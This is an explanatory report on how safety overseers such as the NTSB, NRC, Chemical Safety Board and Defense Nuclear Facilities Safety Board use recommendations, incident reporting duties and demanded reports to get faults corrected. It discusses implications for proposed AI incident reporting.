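# Mandatory incident reporting and safety recommendations as tools of oversight

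## What tools does a safety overseer have short of giving orders?

Most hazardous industries answer to an outside body whose job is to find dangers and press for their removal. These overseers differ in legal power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, writes rules and can enforce them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and publishes advice, which the airline, railway or government department receiving it may reject. The law can also impose duties that fall between advice and command, such as requiring an organization to answer the advice, notify an authority when something goes wrong, or explain a particular problem by a certain date.

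Legislators have begun to require companies that build advanced AI to report incidents, which has revived an old argument about how much such duties achieve. The questions include whether a safety overseer should be able to compel reports at all, whether organisations correct faults sooner when the law makes them report, and whether AI developers should have to report. Answering any of these requires knowing what each tool obliges people to do and when, between a fault and its repair, it takes effect.

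### Five tools

A recommendation is published advice from an overseer that the recipient may lawfully decline. The NTSB tells recipients in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* that "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment." After issuing a recommendation, it relies mostly on persistence. Staff classify each recommendation as open or closed, and usually as acceptable or unacceptable, and ask for an update at least once a year while it stays open. They will accept a different remedy if it meets the same safety aim.

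A duty to respond legally requires the recipient of a safety recommendation to answer it by a deadline, but not to carry it out. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to tell the NTSB in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, adopt part of it, or refuse. The answer must include a proposed timetable if the Secretary accepts, or reasons if the Secretary refuses. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the answer. This section of the law binds the Secretary but not airlines or manufacturers, which the NTSB asks to reply within 90 days, or 30 for urgent recommendations.

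An incident reporting duty is a standing legal duty to notify an authority whenever a defined kind of event occurs. Under the US federal regulation *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), reactor operators must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one hour if they declare an emergency, within four hours if they begin a shutdown required by the plant's technical specifications, and within eight hours if they find a main safety barrier seriously degraded. They must also submit a fuller written report within 60 days of discovery, under *Licensee event report system* (eCFR).

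A demanded report is one that an overseer orders on a named problem by a set date. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons sites, can impose reporting requirements that bind the Secretary of Energy, although its advice on the design of a new site cannot delay construction. Unlike a standing duty to report, this tool requires the overseer to suspect something already, because nobody can order a report on a problem that nobody outside the plant has heard of.

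A binding order is a legally enforceable instruction to change or stop an activity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs the reporting of safety events in civil aviation, comes close to requiring such an order in some cases. If a national authority judges an airline's remedy inadequate, it must ensure that the airline does more, and it could hardly do so without the power to compel the airline.

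Short of giving orders, a safety overseer can require incident reports to get information and issue recommendations to give advice. A legislature can provide for both. Bodies that can advise already exist in several industries, and the practical choice is whether to give them the power to compel information as well. Without that power, an overseer learns of trouble from its own investigations, from volunteers, or from the news. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining the two tools in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). Companies would have to report certain AI incidents, and an independent board would investigate the significant ones and issue recommendations.

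Even if an overseer can compel information, an organisation could report every incident on time, deliver every demanded report and answer every recommendation with a reasoned refusal, and still leave the fault in place without breaking the law. Only a binding order rules that out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission narrowed what operators must report in *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000), keeping reports of significant events "where Commission action may be needed" and dropping many of little safety significance. That test makes sense for a regulator that can act on what it reads, but an overseer without that power can only make another recommendation.

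### Who has to report, and who gets to read it

CSET distinguishes three kinds of incident reporting. Under mandatory reporting, regulations direct organisations to report certain incidents. Under voluntary reporting, individuals and groups are encouraged but not required to report. Citizen reporting comes from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. CSET's review of other sectors found that health care's reliance on voluntary reports had left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare, but it also concluded that mandatory reporting alone has limits.

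According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report on how the state might govern advanced AI, mandatory reporting requirements typically apply to businesses, while users and the public may report voluntarily. European aviation regulation also places the duty on people in specific roles. Pilots in command, engineers who sign aircraft back into service, air traffic controllers and ground handlers must report an event within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Their employer then has 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the event to pass the report on. The regulation also requires a voluntary channel for events the mandatory list misses and people it does not cover.

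Whether a report is compulsory and who may read it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A report can be both compulsory and confidential. The European Union rule requires airlines and authorities to keep the details of reports confidential and forbids them to use the information to attribute blame or liability. The public gets a yearly safety review with aggregated, anonymised data. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, takes this as evidence that mandatory reporting can also be non-punitive, meaning that it shields honest reporters from discipline or prosecution within stated limits. A confidential scheme can also be voluntary, like the one NASA runs for aviation in the United States on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. It lets pilots report their mistakes to an agency that has no power over their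 licences.

Safety recommendations tend to be public, as they are under the law governing the NTSB, and publicity is a large part of the pressure an overseer can apply when it cannot give orders. Confidential incident reports bring no such pressure. If an airline confidentially tells its regulator about a cracked bracket, the regulator is the only outsider who can push for a repair. Publishing the report would add pressure from customers, insurers and the press, but might make reports less candid. A proposal for mandatory reporting is missing an important detail if it leaves open whether reports will be published.

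### Near misses

Every reporting duty needs a reporting threshold, the severity or type of event at which the duty begins. Much of the argument over thresholds concerns the near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. In *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, a review of how hazardous industries handle such events, Gnoni and Saleh (2017) treat an accident as the end of a sequence of events. A sequence that stops before the accident is an accident precursor, and a near miss is a precursor that stopped late, with only a few ingredients missing. They add the "accident pathogen", a hidden defect that has no effect until something else goes wrong, such as a dead emergency generator at a nuclear plant, which harms no one until the main power fails. Because near misses share causes with accidents, an organisation can learn much the same lessons from them with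 less harm.

Nuclear and aviation rules also cover many events that caused no harm. American reactor operators must report within eight hours any condition that, at the time of discovery, "could have prevented" a system from doing its safety job, such as shutting the reactor down or carrying away its heat. This rule doesn't cover the failure of a single component if a working backup in the same system could have done the job. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which proposes a similar approach for AI, points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reportable incidents include events that never came close to harm. In European aviation, an "occurrence" is any safety-related event that endangers someone or could do so if left uncorrected. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that the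 EU's AI Act, by contrast, defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened.

A low reporting threshold creates more work, because someone has to write each extra report and someone else has to read it. Sidhu and colleagues expect the burden to grow most where officials review reports by hand. But they also cite the argument that harms which look trivial one at a time can be severe in aggregate, and an authority that sees only the severe cases would miss them.

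### From event to correction

A fault passes through roughly seven steps as it is fixed: occurrence, detection, report, analysis, decision, repair and check. Industrial safety researchers divide the sequence in slightly different ways. Phimister and colleagues (2003), in *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry*, arrived at a seven-stage framework after more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites. Gnoni and Saleh describe it as including a stage for deciding which reports deserve attention and another for telling the relevant people about the remedy. The report comes early in all versions, but safety depends on the corrective action, which is a change that removes or reduces the cause of an incident, not a promise or a written plan.

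An invented case shows how the time adds up. A valve at a chemical plant begins to leak on day 0. A technician notices the leak on day 3, and the company reports it to the authority on day 10. Engineers finish their analysis on day 40, managers choose a repair on day 70, a crew installs it on day 130, and an inspector confirms on day 150 that the repair works.

| Step | Day completed | Days taken | Tools that could shorten it |
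|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 3 | None directly |
| Report | 10 | 7 | Incident reporting duty |
| Analysis | 40 | 30 | Demanded report |
| Decision | 70 | 30 | Recommendation, duty to respond, binding order |
| Repair | 130 | 60 | Binding order |
| Check | 150 | 20 | Demanded report, binding order |

Suppose a new law requires the company to report within one day of noticing the leak. The report now arrives on day 4. If nothing else changes, every later step happens six days earlier, and the inspector signs off on day 144 instead of day 150, a saving of 4 percent. The law doesn't speed up detection, because the deadline is counted from when someone notices the leak.

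The saving grows only if the early report speeds up a later step. An official who has seen the same leak at another plant might explain the cause and spare the engineers most of their 30 days. An authority that can give orders might have the valve shut off on day 5, ending the danger long before the permanent repair. Either way, the gain depends on someone acting on the report, and therefore on the authority's staff, knowledge and powers.

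The other tools also have limits. A recommendation can speed the decision by telling managers what to do, but the overseer needs time to write it. A duty to respond helps only if its deadline is shorter than the time managers would otherwise take. The 90 days that US law gives the Secretary of Transportation to respond would make no difference at the valve plant, where managers decided in 30 days. By demanding a report, an overseer can speed up a slow analysis or require proof that a repair works, but the demand doesn't affect the repair itself.

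Actual laws set their firmest deadlines for the early steps. In European aviation, an organisation that identifies a safety risk must send the authority any preliminary analysis, and any action it plans, within 30 days of the first report. The final analysis is due, in principle, within three months, and the authority may ask for it if it is missing. The European Union regulation sets no fixed deadline for the repair, but the organisation must act "in a timely manner" and monitor whether the action works. A review of the regulation, available on EU Monitor, found no evidence that organisations generally miss the 30-day deadline, although many in the industry called it too short. This suggests that a legal deadline can govern the pace of analysis as well as reporting, but it leaves open what happens to the repair.

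The valve case understates the value of fast reporting in two situations. The first is an emergency still under way, when a six-day delay would be absurd. Reactor operators must keep a line open to the NRC if it asks for one and must report at once if conditions worsen. The second is a fault that exists in many places. If nine other plants use the same valve, a prompt report could lead their engineers to inspect it before it leaks, a benefit that is not included in the first plant's 150 days. Gnoni and Saleh count this transfer of lessons between organisations among the main reasons for regulators to collect near-miss data across a whole industry.

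Someone still has to recognise what the reports mean. Repeated precursor events came before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and investigators found that NASA's processes had failed to reveal how dangerous those events were.

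## How often, and how fast, are safety recommendations carried out?

Since 1967 the NTSB has issued more than 15,800 safety recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, and for much of that time it has reported that recipients accept about four in five. That is a high rate for a body that cannot compel anyone to act. But recommendations usually take years to carry out, and the acceptance rate varies a good deal depending on which recommendations are counted.

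### From the crash to the closed file

In September 2022 a seaplane pitched nose-down into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. NTSB investigators found that a small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the plane's horizontal tail. Without it, a nut had unscrewed in flight and the pilot had lost control. The NTSB sends its recommendations to whoever can best act on them, in this case the American and Canadian aviation regulators and the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The company changed its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they repair or take apart the mechanism. It also warned operators about unapproved seals that made the part harder to assemble, and wrote clearer assembly instructions. The NTSB closed the three recommendations behind these changes in April 2026, about three years and seven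 months after the crash.

According to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, every recommendation starts as "Open—Await Response", and the board then classifies the recipient's reply. A recipient with a suitable plan gets "Open—Acceptable Response", and one that refuses or moves too slowly gets "Open—Unacceptable Response". The board closes the file as acceptable once the recipient reports that it has done what the board asked, or an equivalent. If the recipient had already complied, or persuades the board that the advice was mistaken, the board marks the recommendation "Reconsidered". It closes a file as unacceptable when it has no more evidence to offer and thinks further letters would be useless.

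A closed recommendation may be one the NTSB has given up on. For example, the board asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to put all commercial air tours in powered aircraft under one set of national standards. The FAA replied that its existing approach and a new rule on safety management had dealt with the problem. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* records that the board disagreed and remained concerned, but closed the recommendation because the FAA did not intend to do anything more.

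### What goes into the acceptance rate

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* lists an acceptance rate of 80.5 percent for 1988 and 82.2 percent for 2008, and the rate stayed between 80.5 and 82.5 percent throughout. Such small changes suggest that each figure is cumulative, covering decades of recommendations, so one bad year would barely affect it.

The NTSB's annual report for 2025 lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90 percent. The agency's recommendations page gives lower counts for the same year, 67 and 9, but a similar rate, 88 percent.

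Both rates leave out every recommendation that is still open. At the end of 2025 the NTSB was dissatisfied with the response to 197 open recommendations to the Coast Guard and the agencies of the Department of Transportation. The highway safety agency accounted for 62 of them, the FAA for 60 and the railway regulator for 38. A refusal doesn't lower the rate until the NTSB closes the recommendation as unacceptable, which can take a long time. One that it closed this way in 2025 dated from 2012.

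Following every recommendation from one period avoids this problem. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, took all 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 through 2019 and recorded where each stood on January 31, 2025. The NTSB had closed 80 as acceptable and 29 as unacceptable. It had closed nine more for other reasons, such as the recipient having ceased to exist. The other 69 were still open, though for 55 of them the NTSB was satisfied with the recipient's plans. The same 187 recommendations give very different success rates:

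| What counts as success | Out of which recommendations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable closure | Those closed as acceptable or unacceptable | 80 of 109 (73%) |
| Acceptable closure | All closed | 80 of 118 (68%) |
| Acceptable closure | All issued | 80 of 187 (43%) |
| Acceptable closure or an acceptable plan | All issued | 135 of 187 (72%) |

The 43 percent figure is the best guide to what recipients had finished five to ten years after the NTSB wrote to them. It will rise as recipients carry out their plans, and it will reach 80 percent, close to the NTSB's historical rate, if they eventually carry out all 69 open recommendations. That would require the FAA and others to change their positions on the 14 recommendations for which the NTSB found their responses unacceptable.

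An acceptable closure is also weaker evidence of a repair than it sounds. The NTSB's definition requires the recipient's response to indicate that it has completed the action, but doesn't require an inspection. Some recommendations require very little. After a fire on a passenger ship in Boston Harbor, the Passenger Vessel Association told its members about the accident and the precautions that might have helped. The NTSB lists this among its adopted recommendations, although any improvement in ship safety depended on what the members did with the information.

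Roggow's data suggest that the NTSB does not owe its acceptance rate to asking mostly for easy changes. More than half of the 187 recommendations concerned management, staffing or regulation, and many asked the FAA to change its rules or guidance. Recommendations in this group fared worse than the rest, making up 46 percent of the acceptable closures, 62 percent of the unacceptable ones and 79 percent of the open recommendations with an unacceptable response. Recommendations about how people work with equipment showed the opposite pattern, making up 26 percent of acceptable closures and 14 percent of unacceptable ones. The groups are small and Roggow ran no statistical tests, but the figures show how an overseer could raise its acceptance rate by recommending easier changes.

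The acceptance rate leaves out some of the easiest fixes because companies make them during the investigation. After a crane's wire rope failed on a cargo ship in Houston, for example, the operator decided to replace such ropes every five years. The NTSB lists changes like this separately as "safety actions" and claimed 356 of them in 2025. The acceptance rate therefore understates the NTSB's influence.

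### Years to closure

Roggow split the 118 closed recommendations into three groups by how long they took to close. The fastest third took up to 958 days, the middle third up to 1,766 (4.8 years) and the slowest third up to 2,836 (nearly eight years). Another 69 recommendations were still open, all of them more than five years old. More than half of the 187 recommendations therefore either took more than 4.8 years to close or were still open.

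Closure dates can overstate the delay in removing a danger. In one urgent recommendation, the NTSB asked the FAA to ban commercial flights with open doors if passengers wore harnesses they could not quickly release. The FAA banned such flights three days later, but the NTSB took 129 days to close the recommendation. The FAA could act that fast because it could issue a binding order.

Most changes to federal rules take far longer. News21's 2010 analysis, *Travel Safety Recommendations Ignored for Years*, found that the average time to carry out a recommendation had risen from 3.4 years to 5.4 over the previous decade. The FAA and the aviation industry averaged nearly four years, and the highway safety agencies almost eight. These averages make the record look better than it is, because they cover only recommendations that recipients carried out to the NTSB's satisfaction. They leave out the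 quarter that were still pending or that the board had replaced or given up on.

News21 blamed industry lobbying, close ties between agencies and the companies they regulate, slow rulemaking and the NTSB's lack of legal authority. Cost matters too. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston, Sterman and colleagues for *Up in the Air* that FAA rules have to pass a cost-benefit analysis, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it likes. In the correspondence on FAA responses that the NTSB had rated unacceptable, the reporters found the word "cost" in 90 cases and references to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29.

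In 2016 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require flight data recorders, and programmes to monitor the data, at charter and other on-demand operators. It has repeated the recommendation five times. Featherston and colleagues counted at least 19 deaths in the later accidents that led the NTSB to repeat its advice, including nine in the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The FAA had received the same advice after several fatal crashes and still had not adopted it. Recorders might not have prevented those 19 deaths, since someone still has to act on the information they give operators about risky flying.

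### Positive train control

The NTSB's best-known long campaign was for positive train control, a system that automatically slows or stops a train that is going too fast, has missed a signal or is about to enter track where people are working. The campaign began after two Penn Central commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, in August 1969, killing four people and injuring 43. Over the next five decades the NTSB investigated 154 accidents that it believed the technology would have prevented. Jennifer Homendy, then a member of the board and now its chair, said those accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to Trains magazine.

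Congress made the system compulsory in 2008. According to Progressive Railroading, the first deadline was December 2015, later extended to the end of 2018 and, for some railways, to December 31, 2020. In January 2021 the NTSB (2021) announced that the railways had met the final deadline and that it would close three key recommendations on the subject. The whole process took half a century, including 12 years after the system became law.

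Supporters and critics of the NTSB read this history differently. The Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* treats it as typical of how the agency improves safety, by spotting a pattern across accidents and then publicising the remedy. Railway Age's *PTC's 50th Anniversary?* disputes the claim that the NTSB had been asking for positive train control all along. It notes that the original recommendation, from October 1970, only asked the railway regulator to "study the feasibility of requiring a form of automatic train control" at places where passenger trains had to meet other trains. The system railways eventually installed does much more and relies on GPS, which did not exist in 1970.

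The critic has a point about the early years, when railways could not have bought the system they now use, but the technology existed well before the delay ended. In 2017, nine years after Congress had required the system and two years after the original deadline, an Amtrak train crashed south of Seattle on a new route that had opened without it, killing three people. The Associated Press' *Toll of railroads' speed control lag* reported that by then the NTSB had linked 298 deaths and nearly $385 million in property damage to the lack of the system.

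This delay had more to do with the lack of a legal requirement than with a lack of information. The system was installed across the network only after a law required it, following 38 years of advice. Missing information explains little of the delay, because the NTSB had investigated about three preventable accidents a year and repeatedly published the remedy. A duty to report incidents might have added a count of near misses, such as trains that ran past a stop signal without hitting anything, and that count might have strengthened the economic case. But it is hard to see why it would have persuaded railways that hundreds of deaths had not. James Hall, a former NTSB chairman, said it had taken a "tombstone mentality" to make lawmakers act at all, and Congress then weakened its own mandate by extending the deadline.

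A similar gap has opened since an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB concluded that the airspace design posed an intolerable risk and issued urgent recommendations that March. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The NTSB's final report in January 2026 made 50 recommendations. Six months later, Homendy complained in WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026) that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps".

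In a statement that summer, the NTSB credited Congress with historic steps but noted that lawmakers had left for their August recess without passing a final bill. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* describes two competing bills, one from each chamber. One of the NTSB's recommendations is to require cockpit equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. In simulations, this equipment could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision. As with positive train control, investigators have identified the remedy, but operators still need to be required to buy it.

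### The Chemical Safety Board's missing rule

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents and, like the NTSB, issues recommendations that it cannot enforce. It classifies replies in much the same way. The CSB's *Recommendation Statuses* includes a category of unacceptable closure for recipients that have not answered within 270 days. It also describes periodic surveys of recipients of major closed recommendations to see whether they still follow them, a check that the NTSB's closure categories lack. The surveys matter because a company can change a procedure to satisfy investigators and reverse the change a few years later.

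A 1990 law required the CSB to write regulations obliging companies to report accidental chemical releases. The board still had not done so in December 2017, when Air Alliance Houston and other public interest groups sued, about three months after a chemical release at a plant owned by Arkema. In February 2019 Judge Amit Mehta ruled for the groups and gave the board 12 months to issue a rule. He called its inaction "an egregious abdication of a statutory obligation", as Akin Gump's *Expect New Chemical Safety Board Reporting Regs By Fall* reports. The board appealed but dropped the appeal that August, according to Business Insurance's *Chemical safety board withdraws appeal over accident reporting* (2019).

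The CSB's *Accidental Release Reporting* rule, published in February 2020, requires companies and others to report accidental releases into the open air that the board has the power to investigate. The board can use these reports to learn where accidents have happened and decide whether to send investigators, but the rule gives it no new power to make companies repair anything.

In 1990, Congress required the board to set up a system for collecting incident reports. *Feds Given 12 Months to Release Chemical Safety Rule* (Hayes, 2019) reported a court's finding that the board had failed to do so for 29 years. The board issued a rule only after the court set a deadline, about a year after the order. An agency with a legal duty to collect reports may still not set up the system, and a law that sets no deadline may need a lawsuit before it has any effect.

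### What a duty to respond adds

The FAA, like the federal pipeline and hazardous materials agency, PHMSA, has a duty to respond to the NTSB, so its record shows what that duty achieves on its own. In 1996 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FAA's first replies also include target dates for any action it agreed to take, and the Department of Transportation accepted this. A target date gives the NTSB a specific date to follow up on, but missing it does not violate any legal requirement to take the action.

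A duty to respond is clearly useful when recipients would otherwise stay silent. Roggow found that some industry associations never answered the NTSB, which leaves investigators unable to tell whether the recipient disagrees, lacks money or has ignored the letter. When a recipient answers, the NTSB can check its claims. For example, the Coast Guard told the NTSB that it had met the aim of a recommendation on testing its civilian staff after accidents. NTSB staff read the new policy and found that it covered drugs but did not require alcohol tests.

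It is much less certain that the duty to respond changes what recipients do. In two recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA and three private air traffic contractors to teach controllers about recent midair collisions and to brief staff on the errors behind them. The contractors did so to the NTSB's satisfaction, but the FAA, which is legally required to respond, did not. This is only one example, and the contractors may have had fewer people to train. Still, the FAA's 60 open recommendations with unacceptable responses show that an agency can meet a duty to respond for years while disagreeing with the advice.

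Publication gives the duty to respond some of its force. A 2024 law requires the NTSB to report each recommendation it made to the Department of Transportation or the Coast Guard and then closed as unacceptable, along with the recipient's answer and the NTSB's reasons. Anyone, including a member of Congress who wants to change the law, can now read why the FAA refused to define "aerial work" in its regulations and why the NTSB thinks operators could exploit the gap.

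### The case for advice without compulsion

The NTSB's defenders can argue that it gives better advice because it cannot give orders. It can recommend what would prevent the next crash without having to prove that a remedy's benefits exceed its cost, and leave others to weigh that cost. It can also criticise the regulator freely, and 131 of the 187 recommendations Roggow studied went to the FAA. If the NTSB wrote and enforced aviation rules, its investigators would often have to find fault with their own agency. Witnesses may also speak more openly to investigators who cannot punish them, a claim that research on confidential aviation reporting tests more directly.

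The records support the point about criticism, since they show that the NTSB publicly blames the FAA, repeats its recommendations when ignored and records its dissatisfaction. The closure figures are little help in judging how candid witnesses were, because they don't cover what witnesses held back. The NTSB also isn't wholly separate from enforcement. It hears appeals from pilots and mechanics against FAA penalties, although it doesn't bring the cases itself.

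The NTSB's record is hardest to defend on speed. Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB in 2010, acknowledged to News21 that it often asks for things that are "complicated, expensive or difficult to implement", and said that persistence pays off in the end. It often does, but people can die during the delay. By 2010 the NTSB had also given up on 1,952 recommendations, about one in six of all it had made, according to News21.

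Recommendations were carried out faster when a body with legal power took them up, while the investigators stayed independent. The FAA stopped the open-door flights within three days. In October 2021, oil leaked from a pipeline off Huntington Beach, California, that a ship's anchor had struck, and the NTSB recommended better monitoring of ships at anchor. In December 2025, lawmakers put several of the changes into a Coast Guard bill, with a one-year deadline for reorganising the anchorages.

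An advisory body can require companies to report accidents without having the power to order repairs. The US Chemical Safety Board has done so since 2020, and it can still criticise regulators as freely as before. The main drawback may be that companies become more guarded about explaining accidents they are required to report.

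## What happens when one body can both recommend and demand reports?

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) can send the Secretary of Energy recommendations on US nuclear weapons sites and can also demand reports. Because the same experts use both tools on the same department, the tools' results are easier to compare here than across agencies in different industries. But the record is limited, and since late 2025 the department has left many of the Board's requests unanswered, whichever tool the Board used.

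Before 1988, the Department of Energy (DOE) both ran the weapons plants and regulated their safety. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), drawing on a Library of Congress history, describes how the urgency of maintaining a nuclear deterrent had put production ahead of safety. As the Cold War waned, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned attention to safety, and lawmakers came to doubt that DOE could protect people without independent oversight. Congress created the Board in September 1988. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by a DOE official, similarly cites growing concern at the time about how well DOE protected workers and the public.

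Congress left DOE as both operator and regulator of the plants. The Board cannot write rules for the plants or penalise anyone who breaks existing ones, so its influence depends on its ability to gather information and persuade others.

### What the Board can see and ask

DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) gives the Board five members, all nuclear safety experts whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, and up to 130 staff. The Secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever sites, people and information it considers necessary. The Secretary may withhold information only from someone who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. Every January and July, the Board and the Secretary must each tell Congress which written requests the Secretary has refused, and the Secretary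 must explain why.

The Board can station inspectors at the ten sites and has them at five. It can hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and documents. If someone ignores a subpoena, the Board can ask a federal court to order them to comply, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. The statute doesn't provide this kind of court enforcement for any of the Board's other powers. The Board's functions don't include the safety of the weapons themselves, but it may see weapons information it needs for its work on the plants.

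### From draft to repair

The Board must send a draft recommendation to the Secretary at least 30 days before the final version. Congress added this step in 2013, according to Counsel Stack's *Board recommendations*. It gives the department a chance to correct mistakes before the public sees them, but adds a month. The Board and the Secretary then exchange views in public, except for classified material.

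| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Send draft for comment | Board | At least 30 days before the final version |
| Publish final recommendation | Board | Promptly |
| Accept or reject, in whole or in part | Secretary | 45 days, plus up to 45 more |
| If rejected, reaffirm or revise | Board | None |
| If rejected, make a final decision and send Congress the reasons | Secretary | 30 days |
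| Write an implementation plan for whatever is accepted | Secretary | 90 days, plus up to 45 more |
| Complete the plan | Secretary | One year, or explain the delay to Congress |

An accepted recommendation could therefore take about 530 days from draft to completed work without anyone missing a deadline, or 620 days with both extensions. The Secretary may start work sooner. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, it skips the draft and the comment periods, and the President decides whether to accept the recommendation.

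These rules go further than the Secretary of Transportation's duty to respond, because a Secretary of Energy who accepts a recommendation must write a plan and carry it out. But in some cases the Secretary of Energy can give an explanation instead of making the repair, at least for a time. If the work will take more than a year, the Secretary must tell Congress why and when it will end. If the Secretary decides that the work is unaffordable or would interfere with supplying the weapons stockpile, the Secretary must report this to the President and Congress.

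### How a demanded report works

The statute sets out the power to demand reports in only two sentences, one of which extends it to classified information. The duty to report falls on the Secretary, not the contractors who run the plants. The Secretary gets no draft of the demand to comment on and cannot decline it.

The statute sets no deadline, so the Board sets one in each letter. In March 2026 it gave DOE 30 days to describe planned changes to nuclear safety standards. With that deadline, the Board could have a full answer in the time the Secretary gets just to comment on a draft recommendation. The Board allowed 180 days for a response to an investigation at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. Some demands recur every year.

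The statute calls these requirements binding but sets no penalty for a late report and no standard for judging a poor one. The Board can write again, hold a hearing, issue a recommendation or complain to Congress. It could perhaps also subpoena the information and ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but it did not mention this option in the covering letters of its two main protests to DOE and Congress in 2026.

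### Which tool the Board uses

According to GAO, the Board sent DOE 20 letters with technical reports on safety problems in fiscal year 2024, and 10 of the letters demanded a report. The Board issued a recommendation in January 2024 and had not issued another by September 2025. These figures suggest that the Board demands reports far more often than it makes recommendations, though one year's figures can't show a trend.

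The Board also uses the two tools for different problems. Its January 2024 recommendation concerned the movement of radioactive material around Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The Board found that the site had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle going off a cliff, and it wanted the laboratory's safety document corrected and DOE's rules for on-site transport strengthened. One of the reports it demanded that year was about a single assumption in the design of a plutonium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before receiving any radiation. The Board pointed out that this didn't match the assumptions behind DOE's other plutonium plants, and asked the department to explain.

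The Board described this division of labour in its 2003 annual report. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), the Board said that recommendations had worked best for broad matters affecting much of the weapons complex, while mandatory reporting had made DOE respond faster to important safety issues. This is the most direct claim on record that requiring reports works faster than issuing recommendations, but the Board was judging its own tools. It also claimed only that DOE responded faster, and DOE can respond to a problem long before fixing it.

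The Board does not choose between the two tools at random, so any comparison of their results is only suggestive. If it uses recommendations for broad problems, which tend to be expensive to fix, those recommendations will take longer to carry out even if the choice of tool makes no difference.

With that caution, the first half of 2026 offers a small comparison. In a July report to Congress, DNFSB (2026) said that DOE had answered three of its demands for reports, and listed at least six unanswered ones. Over the same period, DOE met none of the commitments it had made in response to recommendations. The overdue commitments came from a 2020 recommendation on nuclear safety requirements. DOE did better on the demanded reports, but writing a report is usually easier than changing safety requirements.

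### Tritium at Savannah River, parts at Pantex

The Board has tried both tools on one problem, the safety of the Savannah River plants that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. It issued a recommendation in 2019, which DOE rejected. On October 4, 2023, the Board responded by ordering the department to report every year on its progress in upgrading safety systems and completing related analysis. The aim was to protect people working near the plants from large doses of tritium after a severe accident, such as a fire started by an earthquake. In April 2026, the Board complained in a letter to the Secretary that the report due on April 4 had not arrived (DNFSB, 2026), and the report was still missing in July.

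The wording of the 2023 order suggests that DOE was making some improvements even though it had rejected the recommendation. The Board's demand for annual reports let it keep asking about advice that the Secretary had lawfully declined. But more than six years after the recommendation, the correspondence records no finished repair, and without the missing report outsiders can't tell how much work remains.

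In the Pantex case, the Board demanded a report without first issuing a recommendation. Workers had alleged problems with quality assurance for components that keep nuclear explosives safe while the plant assembles, dismantles and refurbishes them. The Board opened a formal investigation, and on October 17, 2025, it sent DOE 19 opportunities for improvement, highlighting the five most important. It wanted a report and a briefing by April 15, 2026. By July 10, DOE had provided neither.

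Neither case has a confirmed correction, so the two cases don't establish which tool gets a fault repaired sooner. They do show that the Secretary can ignore a binding demand for months, as the FAA may lawfully do with the NTSB's advice.

### Order 140.1 and the fight over access

The Board depends heavily on routine access to meetings, documents and databases to find problems that justify demanding a report. From 1996, a departmental manual, first written in collaboration with the Board, set out how DOE staff should cooperate. In May 2018 the department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, which it drafted mostly on its own.

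DOE argued that the manual was out of date and blurred the line between the department, which is responsible for safety, and the Board, its outside adviser. GAO's account of the dispute shows that DOE was right on some details. According to the manual, for example, the Board could accept or reject DOE's implementation plans, a power the statute does not give it.

At a hearing that August, Board staff testified that they had struggled to get information since May, including information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos (Insurance Journal, 2018). DOE officials denied changing their approach to safety. A month later, the Board's chairman wrote to the Secretary that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish" the Board's ability to do its job, partly by excluding workers on the sites from its oversight.

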